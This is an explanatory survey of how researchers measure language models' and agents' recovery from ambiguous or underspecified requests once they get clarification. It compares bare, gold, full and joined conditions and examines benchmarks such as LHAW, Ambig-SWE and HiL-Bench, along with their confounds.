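# Measuring how well language models recover from ambiguous requests when they get clarification

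## What recovery from ambiguity means and why it is measured

People often give language models requests that are incomplete or can be read in more than one way. A model usually does worse on such a request than on a complete one, but asking a clarifying question and getting an answer can regain part of the lost performance. Recovery from ambiguity is the part regained. Researchers measure it by giving a model the same task several times with different amounts of information and comparing the scores. This practice comes from research on question answering. Since 2025, much of the work has concerned agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser or a file system to carry out a task over many steps.

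### A request with the colour missing

One task in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software firm, requires the model to find a workbook on the firm's shared drive and make a formatted version of one sheet. The request specifies sky blue (#87CEEB) for the header cells and horizontal centring for all the values. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from requests like this one. In one of their versions, the first formatting instruction reads only "Change the background color of top-header cells", and a later one omits the centring.

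The user still wants sky blue. The model can guess among some sixteen million colour codes. It can also search the drive for a style guide or an older workbook with coloured headers, though these may not exist, or it can ask the user.

A request is underspecified when it lacks information the model needs to do what the user intends. It is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different results. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found many ambiguous requests among real Google searches. One user asked when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer is 4 November 2001 if the user meant the London premiere and 16 November if they meant the release in cinemas. Someone who types that question may not know it has two answers.

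The literature does not consistently distinguish "ambiguous" from "underspecified". Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, call "When did he land on the moon?" ambiguous, although it is only missing a name, while *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes the questions in AmbigQA as underspecified. Linguists make finer distinctions, separating ambiguity from vagueness, semantic underspecification and subjectivity (*Let Me Clarify*, 2026). The difference matters for evaluation because a wrong answer to an ambiguous request can be complete and correct under a reading the user did not intend. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which reading counts.

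A clarification turn adds the information that the request lacked. It can be a question from the model followed by the user's reply, or just a message from the user. A gold clarification is one that the evaluators wrote or checked in advance and that supplies exactly what was missing, which in this example is that the headers should be #87CEEB and the values horizontally centred. When the model asks its own questions, large experiments usually rely on a simulated user to answer them. This is a program, most often another language model, that has the full request and bases its replies on it.

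### Three conditions and the gap between them

Most benchmarks give the model the whole request at the start. However, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of real conversation logs in which users often give incomplete instructions. A model's score on complete requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it will serve those users.

Measuring recovery requires at least three conditions. In the bare condition (U, for underspecified), the model gets the cut request and no clarification. In the gold condition (G), it gets the cut request and then the gold clarification, whether or not it asks. In the full condition (F), it gets the complete request from the start. The difference between the full and bare scores is the loss in performance from the missing information, and recovery is the share of that loss that the clarification reverses.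 For example, if a model gets 2 tasks in 10 right in the bare condition, 5 in the gold condition and 8 in the full condition, the clarification has reversed half of the loss.

The score after clarification is hard to interpret without the other two scores. A model that scores 60% after clarification might have scored 58% without it, or 10%. Other conditions, in which the model may or must ask questions, also test its willingness to ask and the quality of its questions. The gold condition tests only whether the model can use an answer once it has one.

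Many of these experiments score tasks by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. When k is greater than 1, this score can overstate how often a user's request would succeed the first time. For example, a model that succeeds on half of its runs has a pass@3 of 87.5% if the runs are independent.

### The value of information

The measure is based on the value of information, an idea from decision theory that Ronald Howard set out in a 1966 article. The value of a piece of information is the difference it makes to the result a decision-maker can expect. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's decision to ask as a special case of this idea.

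Write θ for the missing fact, *a* for an action, and *u*(*a*, θ) for how good the outcome is. Someone who must act without knowing θ has to pick one action for all cases, and can expect at best

max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*, θ)].

Someone who learns θ first can pick the best action for each case, and expects

E[max*ₐ* *u*(*a*, θ)].

The value of the information is the expected result with the answer minus the expected result of the best guess without it. Suppose an office wants its headers sky blue 50% of the time, navy 30% and grey 20%, and that a correct header is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The best guess is sky blue, with an expected result of 0.5. Knowing the answer raises the result to 1, so the answer is worth 0.5. If the office wanted sky blue 95% of the time, the answer would be worth only 0.05, and the question would not be worth asking if the user's lost time and irritation outweighed that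 gain.

The difference can never be negative, because a decision-maker who gets an answer without penalty can always ignore it and expect the same result as before. A complete request contains everything that a clarification could supply, and supplies it no later, so an ideal model would never expect to do better with the cut request and a clarification than with the complete request. Its recovery would therefore lie between none and all, and would be complete if it received a gold clarification before doing any work.

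Language models do not meet the premises of this argument. In particular, they do not reliably ignore text they should ignore, including text they wrote earlier. Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or with the same information split across several, and average performance fell from about 90% to 65% when the information was split. The models tended to fill the gaps with assumptions, propose a solution too early, and then keep relying on it after they received the missing information. A model can therefore do worse after a clarification than it would have without one, or better than it would have on a complete request whose wording happens to suit it less well.

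Results can also fall outside the ideal range by chance, because the argument concerns expected results and an experiment yields only a sample. Gulati and colleagues removed information from requests and gave it to the agents at set points. On software-repair tasks that lacked a data source or similar input, early clarification gave a pass@3 of 1.00, above the 0.83 of the full condition. On a set of tool-use tasks with the same kind of gap, very late clarification gave 0.25, below the 0.33 of the bare condition. Each figure rests on fewer than thirty combinations of task and model, and the second difference is only about two cases, so neither is good evidence by itself that the models acted irrationally.

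### Question answering, 2018 to 2023

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used the value of information to choose between clarifying questions. They collected about 77,000 posts from help forums for computer users, each with a question that another user had asked and the answer to it. Their system scored a candidate question *q* about a post *p* by going through the possible answers, multiplying the probability of each by the usefulness of the post with that answer added, and summing:

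value(*q* | *p*) = Σ*ⱼ* P(*aⱼ* | *p*, *q*) · U(*p* + *aⱼ*).

When someone posts about configuring environment variables, "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good clarifying question. Asking the make of their wifi card would not help. Asking whether they have one exact kernel version is no better, because they will probably say no and the helper will have learned almost nothing.

Usefulness here meant how complete the post became, whether or not anyone went on to solve the problem. When pairs of experts each picked the best of ten questions, they agreed little more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement), although they agreed much more on which questions were acceptable. If several questions are acceptable, similarity to a reference question is a weak test, and the outcome of the task is a better one.

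In 2020, Min and colleagues instead wanted systems to list every reading of a question with its answer, to avoid prolonging the search with questions to the user. Their dataset covers 14,042 questions, and more than half of those in the parts they annotated most carefully had several answers. Their approach involved no clarification to measure, but the dataset paired ambiguous questions with precise rewrites, which can be used to build a bare and a full condition.

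Kuhn and colleagues built 200 such pairs from trivia questions, for example by turning "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" into "Where in England was she born?" They had a language model with the precise question in its prompt play the user, an early form of the simulated user. The GPT-3 models they tested could label a question as ambiguous when prompted to, but rarely asked for clarification, even when instructed to. In 2026, *Knowing but Not Showing* described the same pattern, with models still seldom asking unless specially trained or prompted to.

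*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) tested how the quality of clarifications affects answers. It introduced CAmbigNQ, a set of 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question. A language model drafted the clarifying questions, and human editors checked them, changing 71.8% of the drafts. A small question-answering model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 55.8 with the checked clarifications, compared with 40.5 with the best that a model could generate without seeing the correct answers. Better clarifications helped, but the answering model also tended to repeat one answer whichever interpretation the clarification selected, and improving the questions would not fix this.

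*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) divides the problem into when to ask, what to ask and how to respond to the reply. To study the third part separately, Zhang and Choi gave GPT-3.5 the possible readings and had it write a clarifying question and the answer for each reading, so the tested models did not have to decide when or what to ask. The tested models then received the ambiguous question alone, the question with this exchange added, or an unambiguous rewrite. These are the bare, gold and full conditions, though the paper uses different names for them.

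GPT-3 answered 22.7% of the questions correctly in the first case, 40.8% in the second and 41.2% in the third, so clarification recovered nearly all of the loss. These scores weight every reading equally. When Zhang and Choi weighted the readings by how people had actually understood the questions, the score rose to 51.8% in the first case and 62.0% in the third, and the gap between them shrank from 18.5 points to about 10. As with the office that nearly always wants sky blue, the most common reading is often the right guess, and clarification then helps less.

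The full condition works as a ceiling only if its requests are well written, and in some of Zhang and Choi's results it did not. LLaMA-2 7B Chat, a small open model, scored 18.1% on the ambiguous question alone, 32.0% with the clarification and 26.5% on the rewritten question. Zhang and Choi attribute this to the rewrites, which read unnaturally and were made by annotators who changed as few words as possible. On a test of logical inference, with readings weighted by how people understood them, GPT-3 scored lower on the rewritten sentences (30.6%) than on the ambiguous ones (41.7%), so there was no loss to recover.

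### Agents

If a model answers a trivia question wrongly, the user can ask again. An agent that misunderstands a request can do more damage before anyone notices. Gulati and colleagues imagine one that spends thirty steps building a table for a quarterly report before it turns out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. An agent's questions are also more disruptive, because a person who has handed over a long task has usually turned to something else. But an agent can look things up, so it may find a detail missing from the request in a folder.

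Pu and colleagues made this comparison in this setting using 285 cut requests from three benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, SWE-Bench Pro (which tests repairs to real software) and MCP-Atlas (which tests the use of outside tools and data services). They ran models current in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On MCP-Atlas, the average pass@3 was 96% with complete requests, 44% with cut ones, and 73% with cut ones when the models could ask a simulated user questions. Opus 4.5 scored 100%, 47% and 78%, but the 100% reflects selection, since Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that this model and two others could solve. On TheAgentCompany, the averages were 66%, 30% and 37%. This recovery is much smaller, but the comparison is rougher because 85 cut requests there come from only 13 tasks.

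In these runs the models had to decide whether to ask for clarification, and some rarely asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96% on the complete SWE-Bench Pro requests and 79% on the incomplete ones, whether or not a user was available to answer questions. It asked in only 11% of its runs, so these figures don't show whether it would have used the answers well.

Gulati and colleagues gave agents the clarification whether or not they asked for it. When an MCP-Atlas request left out what the agent should produce, pass@3 was 0.40 in the bare condition, 0.78 with a clarification a tenth of the way through the task, and 0.80 in the full condition. On TheAgentCompany, the same treatment recovered nothing, with pass@3 at 0.12 in the bare condition, 0.11 with the clarification, and 0.20 in the full condition. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, where success also depends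 on skills such as navigating a web interface. Reluctance to ask cannot fully explain why agents recover so little on that benchmark, since here they received the answer without asking.

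## Choosing which conditions to compare

Pu and colleagues let agents decide whether to ask for clarification, while Gulati and colleagues gave it to them directly. When an agent that can choose whether to ask does badly, it might have asked nothing, asked about the wrong thing, or failed to use the answer it got. To tell these failures apart, an evaluator has to run both conditions on the same tasks, and preferably a third in which the agent must ask.

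| Condition | What the model gets at the start | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Bare (U) | The cut request | Nothing |
| Free-asking (A) | The cut request and permission to ask | A user answers any questions |
| Required-asking (Q) | The cut request and an instruction to ask | A user answers the questions |
| Gold (G) | The cut request | The gold clarification arrives, whether or not the model asks |
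| Full (F) | The complete request | Nothing |

Comparing two conditions is most useful when they differ in only one respect. U and G differ in whether the model gets the answer, so G − U measures how much the answer helps a model that doesn't have to ask for it. G and F contain the same information, but in G part of it comes later. A and Q differ in the instruction to ask, so Q − A is roughly what a model loses by not asking when it could. The model has to find the right question in Q but not in G, so G − Q measures how much it loses by asking poor questions, plus any loss from good questions the user failed to answer.

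### Splitting the gap

Let each letter stand for the average score in that condition. Starting from the whole loss, F − U, subtract G and add it back, then do the same with A:

F − U = (F − G) + (G − A) + (A − U)

F − G is the loss from getting information in a later turn, G − A is the loss from not asking or asking badly, and A − U is the gain the model achieved. If the evaluator has run the required-asking condition, G − A can be split into G − Q, the loss from bad questions, and Q − A, the loss from questions never asked.

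Here are invented scores for two models, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Condition | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Full (F) | 70 | 70 |
| Gold (G) | 62 | 47 |
| Required-asking (Q) | 54 | 45 |
| Free-asking (A) | 42 | 42 |
| Bare (U) | 30 | 30 |

Both models lose 40 points when details are cut from the request, and both recover 12 by asking questions. Perfect questions would recover another 20 for X, which loses 12 by not asking and 8 by asking questions that miss the point, so training it to ask more often would probably help. The remaining 8 points stay lost even when X is given the answer without asking. For Y, that remaining loss is 23 points, and perfect questions would recover only another 5. An evaluator who ran only U, A and F could not have distinguished the two models.

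The identity holds for any numbers, so it is not evidence that its terms are labeled correctly. Whether they are depends on how well the evaluator has matched the conditions. Terms can also be negative. A model may score higher in A than in G because it asked about something useful that the gold clarification leaves out, or because the user revealed more information than the evaluator had removed from the request. When that happens, it is worth reading the transcripts before reporting the score.

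### The same words in one message

The conditions for F and G differ in wording as well as timing, because a cut request followed by a clarification rarely reads like the original. A control that puts the cut request and the clarification in one message can separate the two effects. If J is the score on this joined message, then F − G = (F − J) + (J − G), where F − J is the effect of the wording and J − G is the effect of the extra turn.

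Laban and colleagues ran the best-known version of this control, in a paper that won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school arithmetic problems, captioning tables, and summarising sets of about twenty documents. GPT-4o cut each instruction into pieces, or shards, which the researchers checked and edited. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to stock up 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Four more shards contain the rest, including the melting rate.

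In the FULL condition, the model gets the original text. In CONCAT, it gets all the shards as a bulleted list in one message. In SHARDED, a simulated user reveals at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation and rewording it to suit. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each instruction in each condition, which took more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000. On average, the models kept 95.1% of their FULL score in CONCAT but lost 39% of it in SHARDED.

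FULL is the full condition and CONCAT is the joined control. SHARDED is closest to the gold condition, because the missing pieces arrive whether or not the model asks, but they arrive over several turns. The experiment had no bare condition in which a model had to answer from the first shard alone, so the 39% is a loss from late delivery and doesn't show what share of a loss clarification recovers. The number of shards seems to matter little. Laban and colleagues re-split 31 instructions into two to eight shards, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did worse with two, which is the length of an exchange with a single clarification.

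The 95.1% is partly a result of selection. Before the main experiment, Laban and colleagues discarded any instruction on which the joined shards scored below 80% of the original. This was a sensible way to catch shards that had lost information, but the figure therefore can't show that rewording is harmless in general. Even among the instructions they kept, rewording sometimes lowered scores a lot. Llama 3.3 70B scored 72.0% on the Python tasks in FULL, 52.7% in CONCAT and 51.6% in SHARDED, so nearly all of its loss came from the wording. On database queries the same model scored 91.1%, 87.9% and 35.4%, so nearly all of the loss came from spreading the instruction over several turns. Without CONCAT, both losses would have seemed to come from the turns.

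The models in that experiment are now old, but newer models' scores also drop. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran four of the tasks. GPT-5.2's score fell from over 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 94.7% to 60.8%. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran all six and found smaller gaps, from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Their averages include captions and summaries, where scores start low and have less room to fall, so the smaller gaps are not good evidence of progress. Neither paper reports a joined condition, so it is unclear how much of each drop is due to wording.

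*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. It used the joined score, not the full score, as the ceiling for recovery because the joined and sharded versions carry identical information. After training to handle arithmetic problems over several turns, the models reached 92–100% of that ceiling. The choice of ceiling can greatly change the size of the gap to be closed. For Llama 3.3 70B on the Python tasks, the gap is 20.4 points with the full score as the ceiling and 1.1 with the joined score. The full score is the better ceiling for measuring what users lose by leaving details out, while the joined score is better for studying how a model copes with a second turn.

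*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) applied the three conditions to systems that search a collection of documents before answering. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and seven search methods on 750 questions that each require several facts. Scores fell by an average of 11.7% from FULL to SHARDED when the search used all of the user's messages, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest. With some search methods, much of the loss already appeared in the joined version, because the new wording changed which documents the search found. A wording effect in an agent with tools may therefore come from the tools rather than the language model.

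Two of the 2026 papers dispute the original experiment. Liu and colleagues object that the shards came in random order, which might confuse a model for reasons that have nothing to do with conversation. The drop was still large when they put the shards in a logical order. (Laban and colleagues describe a simulated user that picks the most natural next shard, so the original order may not have been as bad as the objection implies.) Liu and colleagues also dispute the cause of the drop. They blame a mismatch between how users express what they want and how models read it, and argue that reasoning cannot make up for missing information. But by the last turn the user has supplied everything. Their remedy, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request, raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6%. The second model also had guidelines drawn from a few worked examples, but it could hardly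 have succeeded so often if the details were not in the conversation.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) makes the more damaging criticism that CONCAT doesn't control for how the simulated user rewords the shards or for the order in which they arrive. CONCAT joins the shards as the researchers wrote them, while in SHARDED the model sees the simulated user's rewordings, which sometimes blur a constraint or drop a detail. On 107 database tasks, gpt-5.4-mini scored 94.4% with the complete request, 63.6% with the pieces joined in one message, and 56.1% in conversation. The joined condition is labelled "Concat User", which suggests that it used the simulated user's messages as sent. If so, 30.8 of the 38.3 points lost came from wording and order and only 7.5 from spreading the request over several turns, roughly the reverse of what Laban and colleagues found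 for database queries.

Lost information can't explain all of those 30.8 points, since a method that first drew up a specification from the user's messages scored 75.7% on the same tasks. The evidence also covers only one model and one kind of task. Evaluators can still avoid the problem easily by using the same clarification in G and J. This happens automatically when the gold clarification is a fixed text, but if a simulated user improvises, the evaluator should build J from the user's actual messages in each conversation.

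### Empty replies and empty turns

The asking conditions can affect a model's score apart from the answers it receives. If the prompt mentions a user who can be consulted, a model can infer that the request may be incomplete, and writing questions may lead it to think harder about the task. Asking also leaves an agent fewer steps for the work itself. To measure these side effects, an evaluator can keep the prompt and the user but have the user reply to every question with "I don't have that information". The score with this control minus U is the effect of being able to ask, and Q minus the control score is the value of the replies, if the prompt is the same. The control can introduce its own effects, because a model may conclude from such a reply that the detail doesn't matter, or may waste time asking again.

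In the gold condition, the model gets a second turn and often a second attempt. Sending "Please continue" in place of the clarification shows how much the second attempt helps by itself. The effect may be large. In a further test on four of their tasks, Laban and colleagues ended each sharded conversation with a message that repeated all the shards. The message added no new information, but GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 50.4% to 66.5% and GPT-4o's from 59.1% to 76.6%. Part of the gain must come from having the request in one place, and part may come from the extra attempt.

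Extra attempts also affect their main result, because a sharded conversation counted as a success as soon as any attempt in it was correct, whereas a model in FULL had one attempt. This favours SHARDED, so the true loss from spreading a request over several turns may be larger than 39%. *MAIGO* (2026), which tests a training method on the same kind of conversation, scores the final answer instead.

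Spreading a request over several turns doesn't seem to hurt performance by itself. Laban and colleagues split a German document into pairs of sentences for GPT-4o-mini to translate. Measured by overlap with a reference translation, the model scored 41.7 when it got the whole text at once and 42.1 when it got the text over several turns. A model can translate each pair without waiting for the next. In the six main tasks, however, a new piece of information can change the whole answer, and a model that has answered too early then has to correct its earlier work.

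For the same reason, an evaluator who writes a gold condition has to decide what the model says between the cut request and the clarification. It can be the model's real reply, which may be a mistaken attempt at the task, or a fixed line. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by replacing every earlier model reply in 2,973 recorded conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its last answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, but the effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 22.3 points on calls to software tools and fell by 13.3 on Python functions, where an earlier draft may be worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points across all tasks. Because the choice of reply can change the score this much, a report should state whether its gold condition used a scripted reply or the model's own.

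Two checks that Li and colleagues ran would also suit an empty-turn control. Replacing the replies shortened the conversations, so on 264 of them they repeated the filler until it was as long as the original text. The gain was almost the same, at 6.8 points with the repeated filler and 6.9 with the single word. A failed answer may also come out right on a second try by luck. To separate this from the effect of editing, they regenerated the last answer in 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B without changing anything. The edited versions still scored about 36 points higher than these reruns.

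### The three settings of Ambig-SWE

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested clarification on much longer tasks. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems ("issues") with Python software that human annotators had judged well specified, each with tests that check a repair. GPT-4o rewrote every issue as a vague summary. In the Hidden setting, an agent gets only the summary. In Interaction, it gets the summary and must question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, who has the original issue. In Full, it gets the original issue and no user. All six models tested (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder) solved more issues in Interaction than in Hidden, and still more in Full.

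The three settings are the bare, required-asking and full conditions. Because there is no gold condition, the remaining gap between Interaction and Full combines the effects of poor questions and poor use of the answers. A separate experiment tests whether models notice that something is missing, but it doesn't measure how many issues they then solve. The settings also differ in several ways besides the clarification, some of which raise the measured recovery while others lower it.

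The Interaction prompt tells the agent that the user has hidden details that would help, and that its first step is to ask about them. The Hidden prompt includes neither the warning nor the instruction. The Interaction score is therefore a poor guide to how the same model would do in ordinary use, where it would have to notice the missing details itself, and is probably too high. The warning might also make the agent explore the code more carefully, which would help even if its questions got no useful reply. A condition in which the simulated user always answers "I don't have that information" would measure this effect. The simulated user already gives that reply when a question goes beyond what it knows. Vijayvargiya and colleagues made asking compulsory because the models otherwise hardly ever asked, which would have left few answers to study.

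The simulated user also knows which files need to be changed, which the Full prompt doesn't include. An agent in Interaction can therefore learn the locations by asking, while an agent in Full has to find them itself. This raises scores in Interaction relative to Full and makes recovery look too large. Vijayvargiya and colleagues included the locations because they are useful for every issue and easy to track, which makes it possible to see which models ask for such help and how they use it. They add that a real user might well know more than the first message contains.

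Their results allow a rough estimate of this bias. Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained file locations on 9% of issues and solved 59.5% of those, compared with 37.9% of the rest. If the locations caused that whole difference, they added about 2 points to its overall score. The same calculation gives less than 1 point for Sonnet 4. Deepseek-v2 obtained locations on 31% of issues and solved 13.2% of those, compared with 4.6% of the rest, which gives about 2.6 points out of a total of only 7. These estimates are rough because the agents chose when to ask, and may have done so on issues that were easier or harder than average. But they suggest that file locations matter little for the two Sonnet models and a lot for Deepseek-v2. Weaker models don't always gain more, since Llama 3.1 70B solved even fewer issues than Deepseek-v2 but gained only about 0.6 points by the same calculation.

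Another addition probably has the opposite effect, making recovery look smaller. Both the Full prompt and the simulated user include the developers' discussion of the issue, which the agent in Hidden never sees. Vijayvargiya and colleagues added it to widen the gap in knowledge between the settings. The agent in Full gets the whole discussion automatically, while the agent in Interaction gets only what its questions draw out, so the discussion probably raises scores more in Full than in Interaction. The gap between Full and Hidden also includes the effect of withholding the discussion, in addition to the loss from summarising the issue.

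Asking questions also uses up the agent's steps. Most models had 30 steps for each issue, and the Interaction prompt instructed them to consult the user at most three times so that they had enough steps left for the work. A tight limit lowers Interaction relative to Full. Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder had up to 100 steps because they can plan further ahead, so each question used a smaller share of their steps, and comparing them with the older models is not quite fair. Qwen 3 Coder also tended to skip the questions even when the prompt required them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave it an extra phase in which it could only ask questions, since without answers there would have been nothing to compare. This raised its Interaction score above what the common prompt would have produced, and people who use the model without such a phase shouldn't expect the same benefit.

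Sonnet 4 ran in Hidden on only 100 of the 500 issues. It made up for the missing details by exploring the code at length and trying several solutions, which made those runs expensive. The direction of this bias is unknown. If the 100 issues were easier than the rest, the Hidden score is too high and recovery looks too small. If they were harder, the Hidden score is too low and recovery looks too large. The smaller sample also makes the score less precise, since a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points on 100 issues, compared with about 4 on 500. Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that the gain from Hidden to Interaction is still statistically significant. Their test pairs results by issue, so it has to rely on the issues that both settings share. A recovery figure computed from the overall averages, however, would compare different sets of issues. Recomputing Sonnet 4's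 Interaction and Full scores on the same 100 issues would solve that problem without any new runs.

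## Building requests that really lack something

All of these comparisons assume that the cut request lacks something the model needs. If the model can manage without the missing detail, the bare score will be close to the full score and there will be nothing to recover. If the cut has damaged the request in some other way, there will be a gap, but it won't measure the effect of the missing detail. Evaluators therefore start with a complete request that models can handle, remove something from it, and run the cut version to check that the score drops.

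### Choosing the original tasks

A model that fails a task with the complete request will usually fail it with the cut one too, so comparing the results doesn't show the effect of the missing information. LHAW, the pipeline that Pu and colleagues used to make their 285 cut requests, first filters out such tasks. They started with 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and kept the 417 with at least three tests that fail before a correct repair and pass after it, which let them see how runs differed. Of these, they kept the 100 that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three runs. A similar filter left 222 tasks from MCP-Atlas.

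Complete success on TheAgentCompany was too rare for this. Pu and colleagues instead used the tasks' checkpoints, which mark intermediate goals, and kept 13 tasks on which three reference models passed at least half the checkpoints on average. The weaker filter makes the results harder to interpret, because an agent can fail a cut version of these tasks for reasons that have nothing to do with the cut. (Filtering on results also introduces a bias, since some tasks get through by luck.)

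### Marking and removing information

In LHAW, a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) reads each complete request, marks the information that could be removed, and sorts it into four kinds. Goal information describes what to produce and what counts as finished. Constraints are rules, thresholds and methods, such as whether the "top" customers are those who spend most or those who order most often. Input information identifies the files, databases or tools to use, and context is background knowledge such as jargon, business rules or who "the team" is. Pu and colleagues arrived at these kinds by studying how agents failed on 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany.

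The same model gives each piece two scores. Criticality is 1 if a wrong value would make the task fail, 0.5 if it would make the result worse, and 0 if the difference would be cosmetic. Guessability is 0 if the agent could not recover the value, 0.5 if it might discover it, and 1 if the value is obvious. The priority for removal is then

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The name the user wants for an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong name fails the task and nothing in the folder reveals the right one. The name of an input file scores 0.5, because the agent could list the folder's contents. A universal default scores 0, however critical it is. A model predicts these scores without trying the task, so they help in choosing what to cut but can't show that a cut worked.

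A second prompt has a model remove the chosen piece wherever it occurs in the request and list the questions a good agent would ask. The model can use one of three strategies, which Pu and colleagues illustrate with the sky-blue headers. *Delete* removes the colour, *vaguify* changes it to "a specific shade of blue", and *genericize* changes it to "an appropriate color".

Each wording gives the model a different hint. "A specific shade" implies that the user has one in mind, while "an appropriate color" could be read as permission to choose. Deleting words can also make it obvious that something is missing. When Pu and colleagues deleted "horizontally centered" from the same request, the remaining instruction was to make sure that all cell values "are in their cells". That leaves the model nothing to do, and a careful reader might guess that words were missing.

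### Checking the cut by running it

Pu and colleagues then had agents try each cut request several times. They recorded the terminal state of each run, meaning the list of checkpoints that it had passed and failed by the end. If *c* is the number of successful runs and *k* the number of different terminal states, their printed definitions are:

- **Outcome-critical:** *c* = 0. The agent always fails.
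- **Divergent:** *c* > 0 and *k* > 1. The agent succeeds at least once, but the runs end differently.
- **Benign:** *c* > 0 and *k* = 1. Every run succeeds in the same way, so the agent can manage without the missing information.
- **New task:** *c* = 0 and *k* = 1. Every run fails in the same way.

The first and last definitions overlap. Three runs that fail in the same way meet both, so the numbers alone can't distinguish an agent that lacked a fact from one that did a different job correctly. In an example from Pu and colleagues, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range. An agent that lists every user fulfills the cut request but fails the original checks every time. To separate the two classes, a language model judge reads the cut request and the final responses. If every run reached the same answer and that answer completes the task as now written, the request is a new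 task and Pu and colleagues discard it. Otherwise, the request stays outcome-critical.

They compared the three strategies on 233 candidates from the 13 tasks in TheAgentCompany, using Gemini 3 Flash as the agent:

| Strategy | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign | New task | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 146 | 54 | 15 | 18 | 29.6% |
| Vaguify | 173 | 39 | 5 | 12 | 19.2% |
| Genericize | 151 | 54 | 10 | 18 | 27.5% |

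The vaguify row adds up to 229, and its pass@3 also matches a total of 229 rather than 233, so four candidates probably dropped out of that test. Even if all four had been benign, vague wording would still have produced the most failures. Pu and colleagues suggest that phrases like "the file" lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas a deletion may make them notice the gap and ask. But the test measured whether agents fail without the information, so they presumably had nobody to ask, and noticing the gap could only have made them search harder. The ranking also comes from just one model and 13 tasks. The released benchmark uses deletion throughout, with one or two pieces removed from each request.

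A label such as "outcome-critical" describes how particular agents did on a request and may not hold for other agents. On the 31 SWE-Bench Pro requests with this label, GPT-5.2 solved none without a user, as the definition requires, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. GPT-5.2 also solved every divergent and every benign request at least once, as one would expect if its own runs had determined the labels. Anyone who reuses these requests with a newer model should classify them again.

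The mix of classes also affects the average loss. Claude Opus 4.5 had a pass@3 of 14% on the outcome-critical requests from MCP-Atlas, 73% on the divergent ones and 90% on the benign ones. Pu and colleagues chose 50, 30 and 20 requests from these classes, for an average of 47%. With the mix they used for SWE-Bench Pro (31, 34 and 35), these scores would average 61%. An evaluator should therefore report results by class as well as overall. Benign requests leave almost nothing to recover, but they are worth keeping to check whether a model asks unnecessary questions.

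### Gaps written by people

LHAW can turn a large set of tasks into cut requests with little human work. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) had trained experts write the gaps, which takes more work. They started with software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro and database questions from the BIRD benchmark, and made 300 tasks with 1,131 gaps, which they call blockers. About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for countries in the Middle East, which people define differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

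Each blocker has to meet seven criteria, and annotators reject it if it fails any of them:

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Realism | The gap could plausibly arise in real engineering or data analysis |
| Criticality | A solution that ignores the gap would be wrong or unusable |
| Objectivity | The gap has a single resolution that can be stated exactly |
| Vast search space | An agent can't find the answer by guessing or searching within its allotted steps |
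| Independence | Resolving one blocker doesn't reveal the answer to another |
| No contamination | Nothing available to the agent contains or implies the answer |
| Non-contrived | The gap belongs to the existing task and isn't an odd new requirement |

A hex colour code or an exact timeout in milliseconds can meet the fourth criterion, but three retries or port 8080 can't, because an experienced developer would guess these common defaults.

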